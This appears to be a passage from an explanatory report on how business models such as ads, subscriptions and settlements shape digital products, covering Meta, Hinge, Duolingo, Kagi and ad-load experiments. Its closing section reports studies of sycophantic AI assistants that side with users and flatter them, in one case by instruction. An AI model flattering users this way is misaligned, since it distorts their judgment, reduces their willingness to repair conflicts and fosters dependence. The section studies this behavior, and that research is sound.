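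The evidence that legal pressure leads platforms to add wellbeing features became much stronger on August 26, 2026, when Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every state. Meta had recently suffered other legal defeats, including a New Mexico order that set a 90-hour monthly limit for minors, according to Stocktonia. In the settlement, Meta agreed to limit under-18s in the participating states and territories to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a limit they can turn off only with a parent's permission (Meta, 2026). It will also block most use between midnight and 6 a.m. and hide like counts from teenagers by default, seven years after it first tested hiding them.

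Meta also agreed that if TikTok and YouTube sign up, the limit will drop to one hour per app and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5.3 billion of Meta's $18 billion payment depends on those companies adopting similar measures and paying matching amounts. Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is the situation in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where rivals may welcome a limit that binds them all. Meta may also expect its rivals to refuse, in which case it keeps the looser limit and the $5.3 billion.

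Even the two-hour limit may leave many teenagers' habits unchanged. The average in TikTok's test was already under two hours, so if use of Meta's apps is similar, the limit will mostly affect heavier users. Under the settlement, an independent foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing with data from users who consent. The foundation would need data from other companies too, because Meta's records alone can't show whether a teenager who reaches the limit goes to sleep or opens TikTok.

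## How products sold on restraint or proven benefit have fared

Some companies much smaller than Meta have tried to make restraint, or proof that their product helps, a selling point. Those that survive keep publishing figures, while most that fail leave little behind. A list of current successes would make restraint look more profitable than it is, so this section includes several failures. Few of these companies have measured long-term outcomes, and slogans about users' lives don't substitute for such measurements.

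### Hinge and Tinder

The dating app Hinge has advertised itself since 2019 as "designed to be deleted." Its owner, Match Group, also owns Tinder. Both apps are free for basic use and charge for subscriptions and extras such as a more visible profile. Advertising brought in only about 2% of the group's revenue in 2025, according to its annual report. The two apps attract different people, though. The report describes Tinder as "low-pressure discovery," popular with people aged 18 to 30, and Hinge as an app for people who want a relationship.

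| | Hinge, 2023 | Hinge, 2025 | Tinder, 2023 | Tinder, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from users | $396m | $691m | $1,918m | $1,863m |
| Paying users | 1.2m | 1.8m | 10.4m | 9.0m |
| Monthly revenue per paying user | $26.61 | $31.97 | $15.40 | $17.20 |
| Operating income | $74m | $166m | $956m | $833m |

The trend continued in the second quarter of 2026, when Hinge's revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to $203.5 million and Tinder's fell 1% to $457.5 million, according to Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. Match Group (2026) expects Hinge to reach $1 billion in revenue in 2027. An app sold on the promise that users will stop needing it can evidently grow and make a profit, although Tinder still has more than twice Hinge's revenue and a higher operating margin.

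Hinge loses customers when they form couples, but those couples may recommend it to friends. Suppose its design helps a subscriber find a partner after four months instead of six. At $31.97 a month, Hinge loses about $64. It breaks even if half of such subscribers each persuade a friend to subscribe for four months. Match Group says that other people's success attracts new users by word of mouth, but it doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

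Hinge's growth also has more ordinary explanations. It has expanded into Europe and Latin America, and its revenue per paying user rose by 20% between 2023 and 2025. People looking for a partner may be willing to pay more than people who are browsing, whichever app they use.

Hinge has a way to check whether it keeps its promise. Since 2018, it has asked people who exchanged phone numbers whether they met and whether they would like to meet again, a method similar to Couchsurfing's. But in its results for investors, Match Group reports the number of paying users. A fall in that number could mean that the app is failing its customers or that they are finding partners.

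A lawsuit that Clarkson Law Firm filed against Match Group in February 2024 might have produced better evidence. The complaint accused the company of fostering addiction to sell "expensive subscriptions and perpetual use" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The firm wanted Match Group to drop Hinge's slogan and warn users about addiction. Match Group called the suit ridiculous and said its business model did not depend on advertising or engagement metrics. A judge sent the claims to arbitration, and the court case ended in December 2025 (MLex, *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling*, 2025) without any court ruling on whether the apps were addictive.

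Match Group's reply is accurate about advertising but less convincing about engagement. The company's August 2026 results open with Tinder's daily and monthly users, and its chief executive cites gains in daily use and retention as proof of progress. Subscribers who stop opening an app usually stop paying for it, so even a company without ads has a reason to care about engagement.

Tinder now says it is focusing on user outcomes too. In its remarks on the 2025 results, Match Group told investors to expect Tinder's revenue to keep falling in 2026 while it changed the product. The shift looks like the imitation that the competition view predicts, but Tinder had been losing users for years, and one company owns both apps. Early results are modest, with the decline in Tinder's daily users slowing to 4% in the second quarter, the smallest decline in ten quarters. StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH)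 Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reports that the whole group still had 5% fewer paying users in the third quarter than a year earlier.

### BeReal, Neeva and Kagi

Someone can join Hinge without bringing friends, and Match Group says many of its customers use several services. BeReal, a French photo-sharing app, relied on people's existing friends using it too. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, it gave everyone two minutes to take an unedited photo of themselves and their surroundings. It told users it would not make them famous. It had no ads, and investors covered its costs.

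BeReal became very popular in 2022, and Apple named it iPhone app of the year. Its use then seems to have dropped. *The New York Times* reported estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily users fell from about 15 million in October 2022 to under 6 million in March 2023. BeReal disputed this and said it had more than 20 million. The mobile games company Voodoo bought it for €500 million in June 2024, and BeReal has since begun selling ads. In December 2024, the privacy group noyb complained that users who refused tracking for ads got the same request again every day, while those who accepted did not.

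The sale was a good result for BeReal's investors, but the app's restraint didn't last. One explanation is that a daily photo is a novelty that people tire of. Another is that rivals copied it. TikTok launched a near-identical feature within months, and Instagram tested one. BeReal's design also gave people little reason to stay after they had seen their friends' photos, which left little time to show ads and little to charge for. Being able to add BeReal without leaving Instagram helped the app grow, but also made it easy to drop.

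People can use a search engine without their friends joining, so search is a better test than social networks of whether people will pay to avoid ads. Two search engines, Neeva and Kagi, made almost the same offer. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva in 2019. It raised $77.5 million, charged about $5 a month for search without ads or tracking, and later added a free version. In May 2023 Neeva announced that it would close its search engine, and the data company Snowflake bought the business.

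Neeva's founders wrote in their closing announcement that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. Ramaswamy later testified in the US government's antitrust case that Google's default agreements had made it harder to get people to try Neeva. Founders have an interest in blaming distribution instead of their product, but the explanation is consistent with how little revenue Google lost when it made its own results worse. The founders also mentioned a weaker economy, and ChatGPT, released six months earlier, had given people another way to get answers.

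Kagi opened to the public in 2022 and charges $5 a month for 300 searches or $10 for unlimited searches. It passed 50,000 paying members in 2025. If they paid an average of $10 a month, Kagi would take in about $6 million a year, too little for a company with Neeva's ambitions but enough for a small one that has raised little outside money. In 2025 Kagi announced that it would credit subscribers for any month they made no searches. Kagi thereby gives up the kind of income from forgotten subscriptions that DellaVigna and Malmendier found at health clubs.

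The two companies' different fates are therefore weak evidence of whether ad-free search is worth paying for. A few people pay for it, enough to sustain a small business, but neither company attracted enough of them to threaten Google. Kagi's members are also unusual because they looked for an alternative search engine, so other people may be less willing to pay.

### Phones and apps that people buy to use less

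The Light Phone makes calls, sends texts and offers a few tools such as maps, but has no web browser or social media. Its makers say they designed it to be used as little as possible. They make their money from selling the phone, so their income doesn't depend on how much people use it. They crowdfunded the first version in 2015, and the third went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $799.

The company has therefore lasted for more than a decade, but in a small market. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that basic phones of all kinds made up about 2% of US phone sales in 2023, and many buyers just wanted something cheap or easy to use. Simple phones are also inconvenient for reasons unrelated to self-control, because banks, concert venues, employers and friends who make plans in group chats increasingly expect people to have a smartphone.

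Demand is low even though the benefits may be substantial. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block mobile internet on their smartphones for two weeks while keeping calls and texts, which made the devices close to simple phones. Attention, mental health and wellbeing improved on average, but only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Participants had volunteered, so the general public would probably comply even less.

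App blockers let people keep their smartphones but restrict parts of them. Opal charges about $100 a year for its full version. Brick sells a small device for a single payment of about $59, and people have to walk over and tap it to unlock their apps. Opal's price is somewhat higher than the average amount participants gave up to keep their limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A seller can't easily tell whether a customer who cancels has given up or has broken the habit. An annual subscription also brings in the same money even if the customer turns the blocker off early in the year. Because Brick charges only once, it has less to gain from keeping customers dependent on it, but it has to keep finding new ones.

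### Pear Therapeutics and Germany's health apps

Buyers of these products have to judge the benefit for themselves, but medical apps can offer evidence from clinical trials. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized reSET, a 12-week course of therapy on a phone for people with substance use disorders, made by the Boston company Pear Therapeutics. It was the first app that doctors could prescribe to treat a disease. In its trial, among patients whose disorder did not involve opioids, 40.3% of those using reSET stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who had only the usual treatment. The FDA later cleared two more Pear apps, for opioid addiction and insomnia.

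Pear went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion and filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Doctors wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its apps in 2022. Patients filled about half, and insurers paid for about 41% of the filled prescriptions, or roughly 9,000. Revenue that year was $12.7 million, far below the company's costs. Buyers paid about $6 million for its assets, and some continued to offer the apps.

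Corey McCann, Pear's chief executive, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that worked. FDA authorization let Pear sell its apps but didn't oblige anyone to buy them, and insurers had reasons to hesitate. The trial had tested an earlier, computer-based version of the program, and patients in it could also win prizes for staying abstinent. Offering such prizes is an effective treatment in itself. Savings from a patient's recovery may arrive years later, when another company insures that patient. Pear had also hired for a much larger business than it had, just as investors were losing interest in unprofitable companies.

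Germany removed the obstacle that McCann complained about. A 2019 law requires the statutory insurers, which cover about 73 million people, to pay for a health app if the federal medicines agency has listed it and a doctor prescribes it. An app needs a comparative study to stay on the list permanently. A company without one can get a provisional listing, usually for a year, and charge insurers while it collects the evidence.

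German insurers counted about 861,000 activations of these apps between September 2020 and the end of 2024, at a total cost of €234 million, or about €270 per activation. This is a real market for proven benefit, though a tiny share of German health spending. The insurers object that companies can set their own price in the first year, often before they have shown that the app works.

Guaranteed payment did not always keep a company in business either. Aidhere had evidence of benefit and a buyer that was obliged to pay for zanadio, its permanently listed app for people with obesity. In 2023 an arbitration board cut the price of three months' use from about €500 to €218, which did not cover Aidhere's costs. The company filed for insolvency, and another company later bought the app.

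Both schemes mainly pay for an app that worked in a trial, whether or not it helps the particular patient. A 2024 German law ties at least 20% of the price to measured results, starting in 2026. The measures the government proposed include how long and how often patients use the app, as well as their satisfaction and reported health. If use counts heavily, insurers could be paying for engagement, and the maker of an app that cures people quickly could earn less.

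### Duolingo

The language app Duolingo sells a long-term benefit using many of the techniques that critics call addictive design. Its best-known feature, the streak, counts how many days in a row someone has completed a lesson. The company earns most of its money from subscriptions and the rest from sources such as ads and in-app purchases. Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025) reported 50.5 million daily users, up from 37.2 million a year earlier, and 11.5 million paying subscribers.

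By early 2026, Duolingo's growth was slowing, and managers suspected that they were pushing free users too aggressively to pay. Chief executive Luis von Ahn told shareholders that the company would put better teaching and user growth ahead of short-term revenue. The shares fell more than 17% by the next morning, according to TribLive. They fell another 14% when the company later forecast slower growth, which left them roughly 80% below their peak (The Next Web, 2026).

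Users responded better than investors did. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter, up 29%, and revenue of $309 million, up 13.7%. Quarterly revenue per daily user fell from about $5.38 to $4.76, and operating income fell 39%. Von Ahn is betting that some of the new users will pay later. If they do, this will be another case where treating users better pays off only after a delay. In the third quarter, however, paying subscribers grew more slowly than users.

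It is less clear that better teaching attracted Duolingo's users. The company runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, which von Ahn said had mainly improved retention (Sanders, 2026, *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). It had also let people revive lost streaks and arranged promotions with two mobile games that rewarded players for returning to Duolingo on several days. Its staff bonus for 2026 also depends on growth in daily users.

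Duolingo is moving its AI video calls, in which users practice conversation, from its most expensive subscription to a cheaper one with about ten times as many users. Each call once cost the company about $0.30 and now costs less than $0.01. The move probably helps people learn, and the company's tests suggest that it will also be good for revenue.

Evidence that people learn from Duolingo is encouraging but limited. In a 2021 study, the company's own researchers tested 225 people who had finished the beginners' part of its Spanish or French course. Their reading and listening scores were similar to those of American university students after four semesters. But most people who start a course never get that far, and those who do are probably unusually motivated. In a 2019 study by Loewen and colleagues, nine people studied Turkish on Duolingo for 12 weeks. Those who spent more time learned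 more, but only one of the nine passed a first-semester university test.

If time on Duolingo leads to learning, its streaks may help users. Present bias makes people study less than they planned, and the fear of losing a streak pushes them to study more. But one short lesson a day keeps a streak going, and someone can do that for years without learning to hold a conversation. Learners see their streak every day but may not discover how little they can say until they travel. Duolingo could find out whether streaks help by withholding them from a random group of new users and testing everyone's speaking a year later, including those who had quit.

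## Subscriptions compared with advertising

Duolingo earns most of its money from subscriptions and still relies on streaks, which fits poorly with a popular argument about business models. According to this argument, an ad-funded company wants as much of people's time as it can get because advertisers pay for attention, while a company that depends on subscriptions has to make a product worth paying for. Harris used this reasoning when he suggested a paid version of Facebook. Economists have tested parts of the argument by hiding ads from some people, paying others to spend less time online, and checking what subscribers do when their bank cards expire.

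### What ads cost the people who see them

If ads made Facebook much worse for users, people who didn't see them should use it much more or value it more highly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a desktop browser extension. For six weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then it began hiding ads from a randomly chosen group, which cut the ad share of what they saw by 82%, from about 13% to about 2%.

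Over the next six weeks, this group looked at 9% more posts and comments than a control group and spent 6% more time actively using Facebook. The extra time was about 40 seconds a day and could be due to chance, although the increase is clearer with methods that give less weight to a few very heavy users. The effects were similar over 19 weeks. By the main estimate, showing people 10% more ads would reduce their time on Facebook by less than 1%. Hiding the ads did not significantly change how much money people wanted for leaving Facebook for four weeks.

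For another group, the extension replaced many of the ads with ones that Facebook had shown to somebody else. People clicked on these much less. Over 19 weeks, they spent 13% less time on Facebook than their own control group, although they didn't ask for less money to leave. Badly matched ads seem to have put people off more than removing ads attracted them.

These participants had all joined the study by responding to a Facebook ad, so they may tolerate ads unusually well, and the extension didn't work on phones. Facebook's own test avoids both problems. Since 2013, the company has shown almost no ads to a random group of about 0.5% of its users. In 2022, Collis and other economists, most of them current or former Meta employees, surveyed 53,166 users with and without ads in 13 countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small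 share of the choices.

The median price was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey would probably have detected a gap of $3.18 or more. Yet people who saw ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week. The extra time people spent on Facebook without ads therefore added little or no value that the survey could detect.

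Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, combined the same test with their own experiment. In 2023 they recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users with Android phones, and offered half of each group $4 for each hour they cut from their use. The offer reduced Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35. Ads have a much smaller effect, reducing time by about 9% on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. Comparing the two effects, the researchers estimate that ads bother the average user about as much as a charge of $0.68 a day on Facebook and $0.19 on Instagram. They estimate the value users are left with at $3.37 a day on Facebook and $2.10 on Instagram. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in the US government's antitrust case against it, though they say that Meta did not fund the paper.

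A charge of $0.68 a day adds up to $19 over four weeks, about six times the gap that Collis's survey would probably have detected. However, the first figure is an average that heavy users pull up, while the second compares medians. Goodman and colleagues also treat all the time lost to ads as a sign of annoyance, but someone may leave Facebook because an ad has led them to a shop they like. Even at the higher estimate, users keep most of the benefit.

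The payments also showed what Facebook competes with. When people cut back on Facebook, only 6% of the time they freed up went to Instagram and Snapchat, about 14% went to games, and 39% went to activities away from the phone. People who cut back on Instagram gave more of that time to YouTube than to any other app. Very different services do seem to compete for the same hours, as Ichihashi and Kim assume, but people would otherwise spend some of those hours away from their phones.

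An ad-funded company can have good reasons to limit its ads even if few users would leave because of them. In a simple calculation by Goodman and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram would earn the most by showing seven to ten times as many ads as they do now, but the calculation leaves out several effects that make extra ads less profitable. When one person spends less time on Facebook, their friends have less reason to visit, which by Meta's estimate makes the total loss 50% larger. Google found that people click on a smaller share of ads when they see more of them, and advertisers pay less for the additional ones.

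Facebook also seems to adjust the number of ads to the person. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users. Users whom the researchers expected to be more sensitive to ads had an ad load nearly two percentage points lower, so people who don't mind or don't notice ads see more of them in exchange for the same service.

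In all these tests, people without ads still used a feed that Facebook had designed for users who see ads. The results are good evidence that the ads themselves are a small nuisance. But critics of advertising are usually more worried about the feed, which a company may fill with whatever keeps people scrolling so that they see more ads.

### Would users gain if everyone paid?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a Facebook that charged everyone a monthly fee and showed no ads. Profits were about the same as with ads, but users were worse off, mainly because many people who enjoyed a free Facebook would leave rather than pay. They also simulated letting users choose between a free version with ads and a paid version without them. About 17% of users chose to pay, and profits, time spent and the overall benefit to users hardly changed.

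These results depend heavily on how the researchers converted the amount people wanted for giving up Facebook into the amount they would pay to keep it. They multiplied each answer by 0.05, the typical ratio in an earlier study, so someone who wanted $100 to leave for four weeks was assumed to be willing to pay only $5 to stay. If people would pay twice as much, the best subscription fee would bring in about twice the revenue, and profits from subscriptions and advertising would no longer be so close. The amounts people asked for may also reflect a fear of being left out, as Bursztyn and colleagues found, but the simulation counts them entirely as a benefit of Facebook.

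More importantly, the researchers' conclusion that advertising is an efficient way to fund a platform depends on "holding constant the quality of content." Their simulated Facebook shows people equally good posts whether subscriptions or ads fund it. But the main argument for subscriptions is that what people see would change, because a company with no ads to sell would have less reason to promote posts just because they hold attention. The researchers acknowledge this concern and cite work, including their own, on how the pursuit of engagement can lead platforms to favor toxic content. Their simulation supports advertising as a way to fund a given feed, but it doesn't test which business model would produce a better feed.

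### More ads, more subscribers

Many companies sell an ad-free plan alongside a free service with ads. An experiment at the internet radio service Pandora measured how the number of ads on the free service affects subscriptions to the ad-free plan. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The group with the fewest ads heard about 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard about 5. Anyone could avoid the ads by paying $4.99 a month.

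For every 10,000 listeners, one more ad an hour led to about 14 more subscribers by the end of the test. It also led to about 34 fewer people listening at all in the final month, and total listening fell by 2.1%. The new subscriptions were worth roughly $70 a month. The researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from comparing this amount with the advertising income gained or lost, so the test doesn't establish which ad load was most profitable.

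The effect on listening took more than a year to level off, and a one-month test would have found only about a third of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, by Goli, Reiley and Zhang, reports a later Pandora experiment with seven million users. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, while listening again took more than a year. A company that increased its ads and checked the results after six months would therefore see nearly all of the new subscribers but not all of the lost listening.

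Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond to more ads by subscribing. Younger listeners were more likely to leave, perhaps because some of them had less money.

Acemoglu and colleagues predicted that a platform would show free users more ads once it could sell an ad-free plan to everyone else. Pandora's results confirm that a company has a reason to do this, although they don't show that Pandora did. Its subscribers were paying partly to avoid ads, and Pandora controlled how many ads free users heard. A company in this position can sell more subscriptions by making the free version worse, without improving the paid one.

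### Who buys an ad-free plan

In the month before Pandora's test began, about 1.1% of the listeners studied paid for an ad-free subscription. The share among all Pandora listeners was higher, because the study left out people who subscribed throughout and never used the free version.

Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023. They cost €9.99 a month, and Meta later offered to cut the price to €5.99, according to PhoneArena's *Meta could lower the monthly subscription fee by almost 50% to €5.99*. People who didn't pay had to accept personalized ads. In April 2025 the European Commission ruled that Meta had broken the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, by offering only these two options. The ruling covered March to November 2024 because Meta then added a free option with less personalized ads, according to SCL's *European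 Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*.

The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) objected that Meta presented this option late in the process and described it in unclear and slanted language. The European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would give users a new choice from January 2026 between fully personalized ads and ads that use less of their data.

Meta doesn't seem to have published how many Europeans pay, so it is hard to check the 17% in the simulation against real behavior. Even the true figure would be hard to interpret, because the design of the screens may have influenced people's choices and some subscribers may have cared more about privacy than about ads. Subscribers were also buying the same social network without the ads, so a low share would not prove that people would refuse to pay for a better-designed one.

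Meta's *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) argues that many European companies offer the same choice between paying and seeing personalized ads, and that less personalized ads lead to worse outcomes for users and advertisers. The experiment with swapped ads gives the second claim some support, because people used Facebook less when the ads suited them badly. But they didn't value Facebook measurably less, and ads meant for a stranger are probably a worse match than the less personalized ads Meta now has to offer.

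In 2026 Meta also began charging for extra features. Instagram and Facebook plans cost $3.99 a month each and include extras such as "super reactions" and statistics about one's own stories, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). In September Meta added bundles with more AI features at $7.99 and $19.99, according to Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans*. *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that daily in-app revenue reached $1.2 million on Instagram and $528,000 on Facebook. Rojas credits the bundles, but the figures are for the week of September 9, before the bundles went on sale, so the cheaper plans are a more likely cause.

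At that rate, the two apps would take in about $630 million a year, less than 1% of Meta's total revenue even in 2019. The subscriptions include super reactions and story statistics, which give people more reasons to post and to check how their posts are doing, so subscribers are paying Meta to increase engagement.

### What a subscription rewards

Subscriptions don't pay companies directly for value either. A company gets paid when someone signs up and again every month they don't cancel. Netflix earns the same fee from a subscriber who watches two hours a month as from one who watches 60. But someone who has watched nothing for a month has an obvious reason to cancel, so Netflix, like Match Group, has a motive to keep people active, and it starts the next episode automatically. As with Pinterest's heavy users, though, the people who watch the most may renew because they love the service,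 and getting others to watch more may not make them more likely to renew.

Other subscribers keep paying for something they no longer want. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney studied this in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), using records from a large US payment-card network. When subscribers replace a lost or expired card, they usually have to enter the new details, so they must decide whether to continue. At all ten services in the study, which included entertainment and newspapers, cancellations jumped in the month people replaced their cards.

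People may have forgotten about the subscription until then, or they may have found it too much trouble to cancel. In an interview, *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia*, Klopack illustrates the trouble of cancelling with Netflix, where a subscriber has to go to the website, find the right menu and perhaps turn down a temporary discount. The researchers modelled both explanations. In the model of forgetting, people reconsider a subscription in only 18% of ordinary months on average, or about once every five and a half months.

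Inertia raised the companies' revenue by 87% on average in the model of forgetting and by 120% in the model of inconvenience. The effect ranged from less than 20% at one service to more than 200% at another. The researchers think forgetting is the more important cause, but call their evidence for this circumstantial.

Einav and colleagues estimate that these obstacles to cancelling roughly double revenue, which is a lot of income from people who may be getting little in return. They also estimate that the extra revenue would fall by almost half if people had to actively choose whether to renew every six months. Both estimates assume that the same people would sign up in any case. But in an experiment they cite, by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain at a European newspaper, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. Some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel,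 which limits how much a company can gain from them. The ten services also weren't all digital, and the researchers couldn't name them, so the averages may not apply to a particular kind of app.

Forgetful subscribers also give companies a reason not to send reminders. A reminder may bring back an occasional user, but it may lead someone who has forgotten the service to cancel. Where each use costs the company money, as with AI assistants, subscribers who never use the product are the most profitable.

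### When the payment model changes the product

Whether a subscription changes a product's design depends on what keeps people subscribed. In an invented example, each user of a service spends 10 hours a month on it, and 5% of users leave every month, so the average user stays for 20 months. The service can earn $0.30 per hour of use from ads or charge each user $12 a month. Its designers are considering autoplay, which would add two hours of use per user each month.

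| What autoplay does | Extra revenue per user from ads | Extra revenue per user from subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two hours a month | $12 | $0 |
| Adds two hours a month and lowers the share who leave to 4.5% | $20 | $27 |

A subscription removes the reward for hours that don't affect renewals, but it can increase the reward for forming habits. Supporters of subscriptions have in mind the case in the first row, where the additional hours bring in no revenue, so the company has no financial reason to add autoplay. But if autoplay also forms a habit that makes people slower to leave, the average stay grows to about 22 months, and the subscription company gains more than the ad-funded one.

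But if serving users costs the company more than $0.40 per hour of use, autoplay loses money under the subscription even when it reduces cancellations. Costs this high are more likely for an AI assistant than for a video service, though they become less likely as computing gets cheaper.

When most users stay on the free version and everyone gets the same product, the payment model probably changes only who pays. Meta has little reason to build a second feed for the minority who subscribe when it can hide the ads in the existing one. A company is more likely to design for its subscribers' benefit if it has no free users to serve and its subscribers can quickly judge what they are getting. The search engine Kagi comes close to this, since it has no ads and gives subscribers credit for months in which they don't search. But Kagi's founders may already have cared about benefiting users, and might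 have built a similar search engine with another source of income. None of the experiments above involved a company redesigning its product around a different payment model, so the evidence on whether payment models change product design is mostly indirect.

A company can also change its business model after people have come to rely on it. Proserpio and Wilbur, who study platforms and advertising, argue that successful platforms tend to add ads as they mature. They mention Airbnb and the games store Steam as exceptions. In 2015 the head of Netflix, Reed Hastings, wrote, "No advertising coming onto Netflix. Period." Netflix introduced ads in 2022 and earned $1.45 billion from them in 2024. OpenAI has since put ads in ChatGPT. Once a subscription service shows ads, features it built to keep subscribers from cancelling, such as autoplay, can also earn money from every additional hour of viewing.

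## Experiments on what people want from AI assistants

An AI assistant can hold people's attention through the way it talks to them, as well as through features such as autoplay. It may flatter users and side with the views they already hold, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also act like a friend or partner, for example by claiming feelings or disclosing things about itself. Researchers call this relationship-seeking AI. If users prefer such assistants, competition will push companies toward them, regardless of the long-term effects on users. Several recent experiments have tested what users prefer, and the best-known ones seem to contradict each other.

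### An assistant that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. On everyday requests for advice, the models approved about 50% more often than Reddit users and advice columnists did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

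Two experiments then tested the effects of such approval. In one, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read an AI-written reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how the average ratings by people who got sycophantic replies differed from those by people who got critical replies.

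| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds an experiment with 801 people. An AI wrote all the replies that participants read, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those told that an AI had written theirs trusted the reply less, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated would therefore do little to protect users. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the trait that harms users also brings them back.

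But the alternative was an assistant instructed to blame them. If a chatbot blames someone for a quarrel after hearing only one side, that person may reasonably want a different chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The real-dispute experiment therefore compared roughly what people could already get in 2025 with something much harsher. It shows that users prefer ordinary assistants to scolding ones, but it is weaker evidence that they want more flattery.

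### Ordinary flattery and extra flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one and with no assistant. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned either to choose straight away or to chat with an AI model for about three minutes before choosing.

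The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together after a chat, although anyone who took these arguments at face value would have moved further toward their original leaning. The two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and about 0.81 apart after one. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became somewhat more accurate. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the assistant to drive the groups apart.

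Their explanation is that users know AI models tend to agree with them, so users discount the agreement but still learn from the facts and objections that come with it. These users resemble the sophisticated viewers of ads in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Consistent with this, the two groups converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among people who used it less. The researchers did not randomize experience with AI, though, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

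Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant more sycophantic by telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the benefit disappeared, leaving the two groups about as far apart as without any chat. Participants didn't like this version more. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance.

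These differences are tiny, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a sizable demand for extra flattery in these tasks. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, extra flattery would have made people only about 0.1 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o made them 5.6 points more likely. A company competing for these users would do better to improve the model than to make it more flattering.

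Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages about the same decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. All the models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

The flat average is good evidence that competition has not kept raising sycophancy in this kind of advice, but it doesn't show that competition reduces it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like best. If so, the level would stay flat even if it harmed some people. A flat average can also hide a single bad release, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation.

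### Why the results differ

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of neutral assistant that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The researchers had a model answer without instructions to take a side, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In one experiment, 500 people with a personal problem exchanged a few messages with each of three unlabeled versions, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance.

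People who picked the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often mentioned objectivity. More than 45% chose one of the less flattering versions, which is a large market for a rival. But offering users a choice of styles, as some companies do, would leave most users with the sycophantic version.

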